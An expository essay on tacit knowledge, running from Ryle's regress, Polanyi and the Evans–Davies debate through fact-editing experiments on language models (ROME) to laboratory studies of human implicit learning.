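# Procedural competence that AI models use but cannot state

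## Knowing how, knowing that, and being able to say

Tacit knowledge is information or a rule that guides what people or machines do, although they do not state it when asked. Explicit knowledge is the kind they can put into a correct statement. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about the difference for decades, mostly using cases such as cyclists, chess players and patients with amnesia. The difference has come up again with artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such a network can have procedural competence, meaning that it reliably succeeds at a task, and still fail to explain how the task works.

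Grammar is a familiar example. Native English speakers accept "look the number up", "look up the number" and "look it up", but not "look up it". With verbs like "look up", a noun can go before or after "up", but a pronoun has to go before it. Speakers follow this rule constantly, but most have never heard it, and few could explain what is wrong with "look up it" beyond saying that it sounds wrong.

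Researchers have trained a neural network on records of human chess games to predict the move a person will play next. Given a position, it returns a probability for each possible move. If it predicts well, it will predict many blunders as well as sound moves, so something inside it must track what human players overlook. But because it outputs only probabilities for moves, it can't state what they overlook, or even confirm a correct description of it, as a native speaker can recognize the rule about pronouns when a teacher shows it to them.

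### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the debate its modern vocabulary in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), where he separated knowledge of facts ("knowing that") from knowledge of how to do things ("knowing how"). He complained that philosophers kept trying to reduce knowing how to knowing that, and he called those who do this intellectualists. On their view, an action is intelligent only because the agent considers some truth or rule and then acts on it. Ryle asks his audience to imagine a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and recites them perfectly, but still plays stupidly.

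Ryle's main argument is a regress. Philosophers disagree about its exact form; one reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* runs roughly like this:

1. Whenever someone does something, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Suppose the intellectualist is right, and knowing how to do it consists in knowing some proposition *p* (a claim that is either true or false).
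3. To use her knowledge that *p*, she must first contemplate *p*.
4. Contemplating *p* is also something she does. So, by the first premise, she uses her knowledge of how to contemplate *p*.
5. By the second premise that is knowledge of a further proposition *q*, and by the third she must contemplate *q* before she can contemplate *p*.

This regress would never end, so nobody could ever begin to act. Ryle compares it to a world in which everybody hopes to borrow money and no one has any to lend. Since people do act, at least one premise is false, and Ryle thinks it is the intellectualist one.

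The usual reply disputes the other premises. The first premise looks plausible only for intentional actions, since a clown who trips on purpose uses her knowledge of how to trip, but somebody who accidentally trips over a kerb does not. Contemplating a proposition need not be intentional. The third premise is weaker still. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, and so acts on her knowledge that this opens the door, without saying so to herself. If people can act on knowledge of facts without contemplating it, the regress never starts.

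Ryle has a second argument that does not depend on contemplation. A maxim has to be applied, and people can apply it stupidly. If we add another maxim about when to use the first, people can apply that one stupidly too. Intellectualists reply that if using knowledge of facts always takes further know-how, then using know-how presumably does too, so Ryle faces a regress of his own. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks that much of this exchange misses Ryle's point. He rejected the idea of inner states with propositions as their contents, so a reconstruction of his argument that assumes such states begs the question against him.

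Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001 with a positive account of know-how. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way *w* such that she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation" (their example, quoted in Bzdak's *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, 2008).

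The theory depends on that last phrase. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner correctly believes this, but she may still drown if thrown into the pool. The intellectualist has to say that she knows the right proposition by pointing rather than practically. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this does not rescue the theory, and other critics suspect that knowing a proposition "practically" just means having know-how. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the notion by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a given system can execute. On her account, representing a task practically entails being able to perform it.

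Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that, but both sides separate knowing from telling, so the dispute matters less than one might expect to the question of what a system can say. Ryle held that a man may know how to behave without knowing how to give good advice, because advising also takes the ability to abstract, to express and to impress. On the intellectualist side, *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) treats a person's ability to verbalise a state as irrelevant to whether that state is knowledge. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who can re-enact how he fights a left-hander but can say only "This is the way I fight". It is fair to doubt that a single demonstration picks out the boxer's general method, but it would be odd to conclude that he has no method.

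Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, reverse the intellectualist thesis and treat knowledge of facts as a kind of know-how. Their definition of "implicit" is useful even if one rejects that view. A representation is implicit if its owner cannot express it in language, or can do so only with a relatively large amount of computation. The ability to state what one knows is then a matter of degree, and a model that fails to answer one quick question might answer after more work.

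### More than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, approached the subject through skills and scientific expertise. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride. The wrong idea is more interesting because it means a person can have a skill and confidently give an explanation that has nothing to do with how she performs it.

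Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A person recognising a face attends to the whole and relies on the features without attending to them, so she can say whose face it is but only vaguely how she recognised it. He also drew on experiments in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when questioned.

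*Tacit Knowing* (Malik, 2021) adopts Georg Hans Neuweg's distinction between a weak and a strong concept of tacit knowledge. In the weak sense, the person who has the knowledge cannot spell it out, but an observer can, as a physicist can write down the mechanics of cycling. In the strong sense, nobody can ever put it into propositions. Polanyi believed in the strong kind. Even the weak kind makes a machine harder to inspect, though an inspector may still be able to describe the knowledge that the machine cannot state.

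Some philosophers would say that part of this competence is not "knowledge". When the linguist Noam Chomsky credited children with tacit knowledge of the universal principles of grammar, Thomas Nagel objected, as Malik reports, that a person must in principle be able to recognise her knowledge as her own when shown it. The speaker who recognises the rule about pronouns would meet this condition, but a child shown a highly abstract universal grammar would not, and neither would the chess network. Nagel's condition may well be right for "knowledge" in a demanding sense, but the network's predictions are just as accurate whether or not we call them knowledge.

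Psychologists classify the same phenomena by type of memory. Declarative memory is memory for facts and events, which people can usually report. Procedural memory is evident in improved performance. The classic evidence comes from H.M., a patient whose surgeons removed the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides of his brain to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror.

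Stanley and Krakauer argue that H.M.'s case does not show Ryle's distinction in the brain, because he needed verbal instructions every time before he could begin. On their reading, he retained a growing precision of movement, which is only one component of skill. The split also appears in cognitive tasks. *The Facilitation of Cognitive Procedures is not Dependent on Maintenance of Declarative Memory Elements* reports that people who practised sorting items into labelled categories later made more correct judgements per minute about new items from those categories, even where they could no longer recall the label.

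### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network that works on text. Its builders cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary: how likely this one is to come next. During training a program feeds it real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the right token would have received a little more. The usual measure of error, averaged over *N* tokens, is

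loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens).

The model's error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, so the error is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for 0.01. The training program repeats this calculation over an enormous amount of text. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes the probabilities for the next one.

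These probabilities are primarily forecasts of text, not degrees of belief in what the text asserts. After "The capital of Australia is", a model may give "Sydney" some probability because people do write that, but it may still answer "Canberra" when asked. Measuring what a model predicts people will write is therefore different from measuring what it answers.

The text a user supplies is the prompt. It can include in-context examples, which are a few worked cases placed before the one to be solved. These examples affect the output while they remain in the prompt, but they don't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it, together with training that rewards highly rated responses, to turn a text predictor into an assistant. After that, the model's probabilities also reflect what the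 company rewarded, so they are no longer purely a forecast of human writing.

Ryle's remark that telling is a further skill applies almost literally to these systems. A language model produces tokens both when it states a rule and when it follows it, but training may have built one ability without the other. For example, a network that learned only from lists of chess moves was never trained to produce sentences about chess.

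### Four reasons for a missing answer

Suppose a company trains a system on records of people haggling online, and these people strongly favour round numbers. Why might the system fail to answer correctly when an auditor asks whether people favour round numbers when they name a price?

The system may never have learned the pattern. If so, it lacks the knowledge, and its forecasts of the next offer should not cluster at 50 and 100 either.

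Alternatively, the forecasts may bunch there while the system's answer is still that people have no such preference. In that case, its knowledge of the preference shapes its predictions of offers but not its statements about people. Lazarus and McCleary's subjects were in a similar position when they anticipated the right shocks but named the wrong syllables.

A system might also be unable to state what it has learned because its output is not language. This is true of the chess network and of a system that outputs only a price. A system that does use language can have a milder version of this problem, when the pattern it has learned is some mixture of timing, wording and amount for which there is no word.

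Finally, the company may have trained the system not to say it, for instance by fine-tuning it to decline questions about customers' psychology. A refusal or bland denial is then evidence about the fine-tuning, and the forecasts may be unchanged.

Failing questions about something does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. To answer correctly, the model must have the knowledge, the knowledge must be able to reach the output, the channel must be suitable for expressing it, and training must not have taught the model to answer otherwise. Failure shows that at least one of these conditions was not met, but not which one.

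Failing the auditor's questions can still be evidence that a system lacks the knowledge. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a system with the knowledge would also fail. Suppose the auditor starts at even odds, and a system without the knowledge would fail 95% of the time. If a system with the knowledge would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the system has it from 50% to about 10%. If a system with the knowledge would fail 80% of the time, the probability falls only to about 46%. The chess network would fail every time whether or not it had the knowledge, so its failure leaves the probability at 50%.

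Performance can also be a misleading sign of knowledge. The philosopher Katherine Hawley describes Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. He doesn't mind the smoke, but she unconsciously taps on the cigarette packet, and the tapping drives him mad. She succeeds whenever she tries, but it seems wrong to say that she knows how to annoy him. Success alone doesn't show which rule or information produced it, which is why the philosopher Martin Davies's criteria for tacit knowledge concern the causes inside a system.

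Some AI safety researchers have proposed building systems that contain as little information as possible about humans, partly because such systems should be worse at manipulating them. An auditor who checked such a system only by asking it about psychology could approve one that predicts people's behavior very well. The auditor would also have to test it on tasks where success depends on how people behave.

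## When a system can be credited with a rule it does not state

Noam Chomsky and his followers credited speakers with rules of grammar that the speakers could not state. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could find out which rules those were, since many different sets of rules can describe the same behaviour. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagined two English grammars that allow exactly the same sentences, one old-fashioned and modelled on Latin, the other streamlined. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another school learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

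A rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour accurately, and guides behaviour if it is part of the cause. In Quine's blunt version, a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows it and can state it. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, who learned neither. In the same sense, the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone, which does not have the law in mind.

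Chomsky needed something in between, a rule that guides people who cannot state it. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. If two grammars allow the same sentences, a linguist cannot tell which one guides speakers by checking which sentences they accept. The evidence has to come from something else speakers are disposed to do, such as accepting some transformations of a sentence and refusing others.

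Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking a native speaker which division is the real one does not help, because the linguist has not yet explained what would make a division real, so neither of them knows what the answer would mean. Quine calls this an "oddly warped circle". An auditor who asks a language model which of two equivalent rules it follows has the same problem. The model will answer, but the auditor still needs some independent idea of what would make the answer true.

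Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, gives the example of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit both the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and the rule that slit pupils mean a cat. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would distinguish these two rules. If two rules agree about every picture, however, a researcher has to look at how the network gets from the picture to the answer.

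### Ten names and ten predicates

The philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine in 1981 with a toy language. It has ten names, such as "John", and ten predicates, such as "is bald". Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. A theorist can describe what a speaker of this language understands in at least two ways. One description has 100 entries, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The other has 21 entries: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and a rule that a sentence is true if and only if the thing named has the property. Both assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences.

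Evans thought that one theory could still be true of a speaker and the other false, because he took a disposition to be an inner state that causes behaviour. Wright (1986) quotes his account in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A speaker who matches the list has 100 separate states, while a speaker who matches the shorter theory has 20, one for each word. Two of these 20 states help to explain her reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps to explain her reactions to ten sentences.

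The two speakers should learn differently. Suppose each learns all ten sentences about John and all ten sentences containing "is bald". That makes 19 sentences, because "John is bald" belongs to both groups. These sentences contain every word in the language, so the speaker with reusable parts can understand the other 81 without further lessons, while the speaker with separate states understands only the 19.

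The two speakers should also forget differently. If an injury destroys the state for "John", the speaker with reusable parts loses all ten sentences about John at once. If the other speaker lost ten sentences at random, the chance that all ten had a word in common would be about one in a trillion. A doctor who saw this pattern in a patient would have excellent evidence of a shared part, even if the patient could not explain any grammar.

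Patterns of loss can mislead, though. Martin Davies imagined a speaker who stores 100 separate entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. When a supply fails, she loses a whole row or column, just as if she had forgotten one name or one predicate. Davies argued that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells, so he added revision as a further test. Suppose a speaker finds out that "John" refers to somebody else. If she has a single state for the name, her understanding of all ten sentences containing it changes together, whereas the speaker with the grid has to correct ten entries one by one.

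Revision can even distinguish between two speakers who both have reusable parts. A theory with only 20 entries can build the joining rule into each predicate, so that "is bald" comes with its own instruction for combining with names. If the community starts using these sentences to talk about yesterday instead of today, a speaker with a separate joining rule has to change only that rule, while a speaker with the rule built into each predicate has to change all ten predicate entries.

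*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), which discusses the grid, suggests that evidence from revision may not settle the question, since someone might invent another mechanism that also mimics the right pattern of revision. That is probably true, but the mimic has to become more contrived with each test, and a speaker who passes all three is much more likely to have the shared part than to have a set of pipes that happens to imitate it.

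Wright's objections are harder to answer. Evans speaks of 20 states, but the theory has 21 entries, which leaves no state for the rule that joins names to predicates. On Evans's definitions, understanding a name is being disposed to judge correctly any sentence that joins it to a predicate one understands, and the same goes for predicates. A speaker with these dispositions can already join names to predicates, so the joining rule has nothing further to describe. Wright also asks why anyone should prefer a theory about meanings to the plain list plus a causal claim that one brain state helps to explain a speaker's grasp of every sentence containing "John". Both lead to the same predictions about what she will lose after an injury. They differ over whether that state is about John, which evidence from learning and loss cannot settle.

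### Davies's three conditions

In 1990 Davies asked what it would take for an artificial neural network to have tacit knowledge of a rule. In Budding's presentation of his account there are three conditions. Semantic description requires that the network's inputs and outputs stand for something, as words do. Causal systematicity is the main condition, and it concerns what happens between input and output. If a group of input–output pairs follows one pattern, a single component or process must help to cause all of those outputs. Finally, syntactic structure requires that the inputs in the group share some physical property that sends them all to that component. (The word "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.)

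This gives a stricter definition of tacit knowledge, in which one inner cause produces the behaviour that the rule describes, across the cases the rule covers. The definition puts no condition on what the system can state. A language model that answers "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is can state the fact, but it could still meet Davies's conditions, which concern only how it arrives at the answer. To find out whether a system has a rule it cannot state, an auditor has to examine the system's internal workings and also ask it for the rule.

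Budding illustrates the conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". In one version, the answers to all prompts about the Eiffel Tower have a common cause, and the answers to all prompts about the Brandenburg Gate have a different one. A second version has memorised every prompt with its answer. The two versions behave identically on the prompts they learned from. To tell them apart, a researcher changes one thing inside the network so that the first prompt gets the answer "Berlin".

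| Prompt | Both networks before | Common cause changed | One memorised case changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is located in … | Paris | Berlin | Berlin |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to … | Paris | Berlin | Paris |
| The Sacré Coeur is located in the city of … | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in … | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

The second row separates the networks. The third is there as a check, because a clumsy intervention might simply turn every "Paris" into "Berlin".

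The same test would apply to the system trained on haggling records. If one component produces its round-number forecasts, weakening that component should flatten the clusters at 50 and 100 for bicycles, sofas and concert tickets alike. If the system has instead memorised typical prices for each kind of product, a change that affects its forecasts for bicycles should not affect those for sofas. A system that memorised prices in this way could fit the rule about round numbers perfectly without having it in Davies's sense.

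### Coffee and nearness

Davies concluded that most neural networks fail the third condition. They use distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity across many units stands for an input, and the pattern shifts with context. For example, the network's representation of coffee differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the inputs about coffee, nothing guarantees that they go to the same component. The network would then lack causal systematicity, and therefore tacit knowledge. This would put it in the same class as a table that lists every input with its output, even though the network handles new sentences well.

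Budding replies that a weaker condition is enough, and that language models meet it. The first layer of a language model, the embedding layer, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be thought of as a position in space. Training puts words with similar meanings near one another. Budding argues that inputs with similar meanings therefore need not share an identical property, because their nearness lets the network recognise them and process them similarly.

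In a standard language model, the embedding layer looks up the same vector for "coffee" wherever it occurs. The differences that worried Davies arise in later layers, where a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the surrounding words. So for prompts that repeat a word, the model may meet Davies's original condition at the input, without any need to weaken it. The weaker condition is needed for inputs that share a meaning but no words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark built for the 1889 World's Fair". The embedding layer handles one token at a time, so any shared representation of those two phrases has to arise in later layers.

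The other problem is that the distance between two vectors does not determine whether a network treats them differently. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous landmarks in European capitals, and people write about them in similar ways, so their vectors may well be close. A network that completes sentences with "Paris" and "Berlin" still has to treat them differently, and whether it does depends on what the next layer computes. A unit in that layer takes a weighted sum *w*·*x* of the numbers in the vector *x*. Vectors that are far apart can give the same sum, and close ones can give quite different sums if the weights are large where the vectors differ.

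Nearness can therefore substitute for a shared property only if later layers treat the whole neighbourhood alike in the respect that matters. As well as geometry, Budding cites experiments in which researchers altered a model and observed what else changed. But she also uses these experiments as evidence for causal systematicity, so for language models the evidence supports either both the second and third conditions or neither.

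### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) began the experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by looking for the parts of a language model that matter most to a factual answer. They gave the model a prompt, disrupted its internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, and restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Much of the effect came from the middle layers while the model was processing the words that name the subject, particularly from the feed-forward modules, which work on each token's vector separately.

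Then they rewrote individual facts. They treated a weight matrix *W* in one of these modules as a memory. It takes a key, which is a vector *k* that identifies the subject, and returns a value, which is a vector *v* that carries what the model has stored about that subject. In symbols, *Wk* = *v*. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome they computed a new value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Rome", and replaced *W* with

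*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*\*).

Here *k*\* is the tower's key, and *u* is a vector chosen so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. Multiplying *W*′ by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output shifts in the same direction, scaled by *u*ᵀ*k* / *u*ᵀ*k*\*. A key with a ratio of 0.9 gets nine tenths of the change, and a key with a ratio of 0 gets none. At least in this layer, how strongly the edit affects another input depends on a kind of nearness, measured by *u*ᵀ*k* rather than overall distance.

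After such an edit, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, wrote about the tower as if it stood in Rome, a few blocks from the Colosseum. The edits carried over to most paraphrases of the edited statement and left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding concludes that the module acts as a kind of common cause. She calls the evidence preliminary because a perfectly systematic network would score 100% on both measures, and GPT-J did not.

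Some of the success with paraphrases follows from the position of the edit. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its activity at the word "Tower" depends only on the words up to that point. Two prompts that both begin with "The Eiffel Tower" therefore have the same key there, and the edit affects both. Later layers also turn the new value into "Rome" for wordings other than the one in the edit. This result is more informative, because we would not expect it if each wording had its own route to the answer.

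Still, a strong enough edit towards "Rome" might override many separate routes at once. An edit that made the model say "Rome" after every mention of the tower would pass a test on paraphrases, but it would also ruin the model's answers about who built the tower, so questions about other facts about the tower help to rule this out. Evans's evidence from loss would be more direct. To get it, researchers would disable the component without writing anything new and check whether the answers about the tower's location fail together while the rest survive.

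Later work also weakened the claim about location. Budding reports that when other researchers repeated the experiment, edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. So a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored at that spot. It may still show that the outputs share a cause, as Davies requires. They may share several causes in a row, and an edit to any of them could change the outputs.

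Wright had already suggested a looser connection between rules and inner states. He proposes explaining how pigeons find their way home by writing a program that could steer a bird home and then showing that pigeons embody it, without assuming that each instruction has its own brain state. This approach suits a network that spreads a fact over several layers. But two different programs might steer a bird equally well, which raises Quine's question again. Wright admits that someone still has to explain what it means for a system to "embody" information.

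Some edits broke the model altogether. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced these collapses to irregularities in how the editing method was implemented, and a corrected version avoided them. The collapses are therefore poor evidence about how the model stores facts, including whether the edited facts were entangled with everything else it does.

Implied facts are a more serious matter. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then it is in Italy, and a Parisian has to travel to climb it. Researchers who tested edited models on such consequences have often found that the models' answers about them did not change, even when answers to paraphrases of the edited statement changed correctly. The passage about the Colosseum suggests that an edit sometimes does change what a model says about implied facts.

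Davies's account can accommodate this result, because a network is systematic only relative to a pattern. A single cause may produce all the model's direct statements of where the tower is, while something else produces its statements about countries and train journeys. The result does count against the claim that the edit changed what the model *believes*, because a person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would not need separate persuasion that it was in Italy.

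### Why it may not be knowledge

Philosophers made this complaint about tacit knowledge long before language models existed. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states, which help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs. People have conscious access to their beliefs and can combine them to reach new conclusions. Whatever makes an English speaker reject "look up it" seems to have neither feature. Suppose somebody promises her a prize if her language forbids pronouns after "up" in such phrases. She has the rule in the sense that it guides her speech, but she can't use it to work out that she has won.

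A state can have one of these two features without the other. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later essay that shares Stich's title, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge that a certain principle of syntax is true. He also believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, yet he has no disposition to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. A language model could similarly be able to state a rule when asked but unable to use it while solving a problem. So a model's correct answer to a direct question shows that the information can reach its output, but not that the model can use it for anything else.

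Evans agreed that his speakers' tacit knowledge was not belief. Wright explains the point with a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat sick. A person who believes a food is poisonous can avoid it, keep it from her children, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it avoids it. A speaker's tacit knowledge of the rules of her language is, in Evans's phrase, "inferentially insulated" from the rest of her thoughts, and she uses it only to speak and to understand.

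By this standard, a language model's information about the Eiffel Tower is closer to belief than the grasp of a name that Evans's speaker has. The model can use the information to write directions, correct a quiz answer or set a scene in a novel. If editing a fact often leaves the facts it implies unchanged, the integration is patchy, but it is still much wider than the rat's. A model's handling of pronouns after "look up" may be as insulated as a human speaker's. The answer may differ from one piece of information to the next, so it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general have beliefs or only subdoxastic states.

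*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further, concluding that these states are not knowledge of any kind. The speaker may have no concept of the things the theory mentions, and the states themselves neither give her reasons nor justify anything. As with Nagel's objection to Chomsky, one can accept this conclusion and still use Davies's conditions to predict which answers will change together after an edit.

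Insulation has practical consequences. If a model that forecasts haggling has insulated information about round numbers, it will not use that information to plan a sale. But an engineer could connect it to a second program that tries a thousand opening prices and keeps the one with the best predicted reply. The combined system would exploit people's preference for round numbers, even though no part of it has the belief that people prefer them.

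### Whose intelligence?

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, object that the intelligence on display belongs to the people who wrote the text, not to the model. Their main example is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, the contestant picks one, and the host opens another that he knows has no prize. The contestant then does better to switch to the remaining door. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a "dumb" variant of this puzzle by Colin Fraser, and a year or so later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new human writing that the models could draw on, or to corrections that people put in by hand, and not to better reasoning by the models.

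They then invented a new variant and gave it to a panel of models and a panel of people, who answered very differently. They expect the models to catch up on this variant too, for the same reasons as before. That would not support their explanation over its rival, because models that had become better at reasoning would also catch up. Keeping a variant unpublished and trying it on each new generation of models would be more informative.

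Collins and Thorne also describe "overshadowing", in which a famous answer is so dominant that a model repeats it even when a small change to the question makes it nonsense. If the doors in the Monty Hall problem are made of glass, for example, the usual advice to switch is useless. By Davies's conditions, a model that makes this mistake may still have learned a rule. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would have no answer ready for a new variant, but a model that gives the famous answer to every puzzle resembling Monty Hall may well have a common cause for those answers. It would then have tacit knowledge of a bad rule, one that covers too many cases.

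How a system acquired a competence is a separate question from what produces that competence now. A child learns her grammar from other speakers, but the states that then guide her speech are her own. Evans's tests would apply to her in the same way even if every sentence she had heard came from a single book.

The argument has more force where the relevant knowledge is never written down. Collins and Thorne cite a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper. They relied largely on a sense of the field developed through conversations within a closed group of experts. A model trained on published papers has no access to those conversations, but it may have access to some of their effects, because physicists who dismiss a paper in conversation also tend not to cite it. A model trained to predict citations could pick up that pattern and forecast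 which papers the experts will ignore without any information about why.

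## What experiments on human implicit learning showed

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tried to reproduce in the laboratory what happens when a speaker rejects "look up it" but cannot say why. They expose people to material that follows a hidden rule, then test them indirectly, by inferring what they know from how well they perform a task, and directly, by asking them what they know. When people do well on the indirect test but no better than chance on the direct one, psychologists call the result a dissociation, and many conclude that people learned the rule without being aware of it. Hundreds of experiments have had this outcome, but critics think most of them support a much weaker conclusion.

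### Letters, lights, sugar and a hidden T

Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in a 1967 study of artificial grammars. Such a grammar is a diagram of points connected by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a grammatical string, such as MTTV or VXVRXR. Reber's participants memorised some of these strings without knowing that a grammar had produced them. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge whether each of 44 new strings did too. They judged 79% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing, but they could not state the rules.

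Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced the serial reaction time task in 1987. A light appears in one of four places, and the participant presses the matching key as fast as she can. The places follow a fixed, repeating sequence, such as DBCACBDCBA. Participants speed up more than people who see the lights in random order, yet some of them say afterwards that they noticed no sequence. Nissen and Bullemer also devised a stricter check, in which participants try to predict where the light will appear next.

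Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) put people in charge of a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the player chose how many workers to employ, and the computer reported how much sugar they had made, according to the formula

output = 2 × workers − previous output + *r*,

with workers in hundreds, output in thousands of tons, and *r* a random −1, 0 or 1. The previous output makes the factory hard to control. Leaving *r* aside, if it has just produced 8,000 tons, 700 workers will bring it down to 6,000, and the same 700 workers will then bring it back up to 8,000. With practice, people hit their target more often, but their answers to a questionnaire about the task did not improve. Detailed verbal instructions had the opposite effect. They raised people's scores on the questionnaire but not their success at the task, which left these players in the position of the opponent in Ryle's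 chess story.

In contextual cueing experiments, which Marvin Chun and Yuhong Jiang described in 1998, people search for a T among Ls. Some arrangements repeat, always with the T in the same place, and people gradually come to find it faster in these than in new arrangements. At the end, the experimenters ask people which arrangements they have seen before, or replace the T with another L and ask where the T should be. If people do no better than chance, the experimenters call their learning implicit.

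### What people had actually learned

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed this research and proposed two criteria for judging it. Their information criterion requires the awareness test to cover the information that improved performance. An experimenter who builds a task around a rule will naturally ask about that rule, but participants may have improved by learning something else, which they could have reported if asked.

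Reber's participants, for instance, may have learned which letters tend to go together. Someone who has memorised the common pairs can reject many bad strings without knowing the diagram. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau tested this in 1990 with strings that contained a forbidden pair of letters and strings that contained only permitted pairs in a forbidden order. People were much better at spotting the forbidden pairs, scoring 22 on these and 7 on the forbidden orders, on a scale where random answers score 0. They also knew the pairs when asked, since those most common in training tended to seem the most familiar.

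A person who has learned only which letter pairs are common can't tell an experimenter the rules of the grammar, because she never learned them. She could say whether MT was a common pair. In Quine's terms, her judgements fit the grammar but are guided by the pairs. An auditor could make the same mistake of asking about a rule that was never learned. For example, she might ask a system trained on haggling about a general preference for round numbers when it had learned only that 50 and 100 are common offers.

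The sequence of lights has a similar flaw. In DBCACBDCBA, the light visits B and C three times each but A and D only twice, so people can respond faster just by expecting B and C. In 1994, Shanks and his colleagues ran the task with a control group that saw the lights in a scrambled order with the same frequencies. People who had seen the real sequence but reported no knowledge of it did not speed up significantly more than this group. In a commentary on Shanks and St. John, Carol Seger cited other experiments that matched the frequencies and still found learning, so people can learn something about the order too. They seem to learn it in short stretches. Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland found that people used the light's last three positions but not the fourth one back, even after 60,000 trials.

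Knowledge of fragments does not explain every result. Gerry Altmann and colleagues trained people on letter strings and tested them on sequences of tones that followed the same grammar. The training raised their rate of correct judgements by about 5%, although knowing pairs of letters cannot help with tones. Shanks and St. John replied that people may have noticed something as simple as "the first two symbols are never the same", and could perhaps have said so. Berry objected that they were treating knowledge as reportable when nobody had asked people to report it. She has a point, since the information criterion gives a reason to run another test but does not predict its result.

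### Recalling and recognising

The sensitivity criterion requires the awareness test to detect conscious knowledge at least as well as the performance test does. An open question rarely meets it. A person pressing keys can use the screen, the lights and the last few positions as cues, while a person asked "What was the sequence?" must recall it without them. Failing to recall the sequence does not show that her knowledge of it is unconscious, just as someone who cannot list the guests at a party may still consciously recognize them in photographs.

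Shanks and St. John therefore give more weight to tests that restore the original setting. In the 1994 experiment, people who had reported no sequence averaged 5.7 correct predictions in their first ten attempts, compared with 2.7 for people who had never done the task. Zoltan Dienes and colleagues showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. This was a more sensitive test of their knowledge of the grammar than asking them to judge whole strings.

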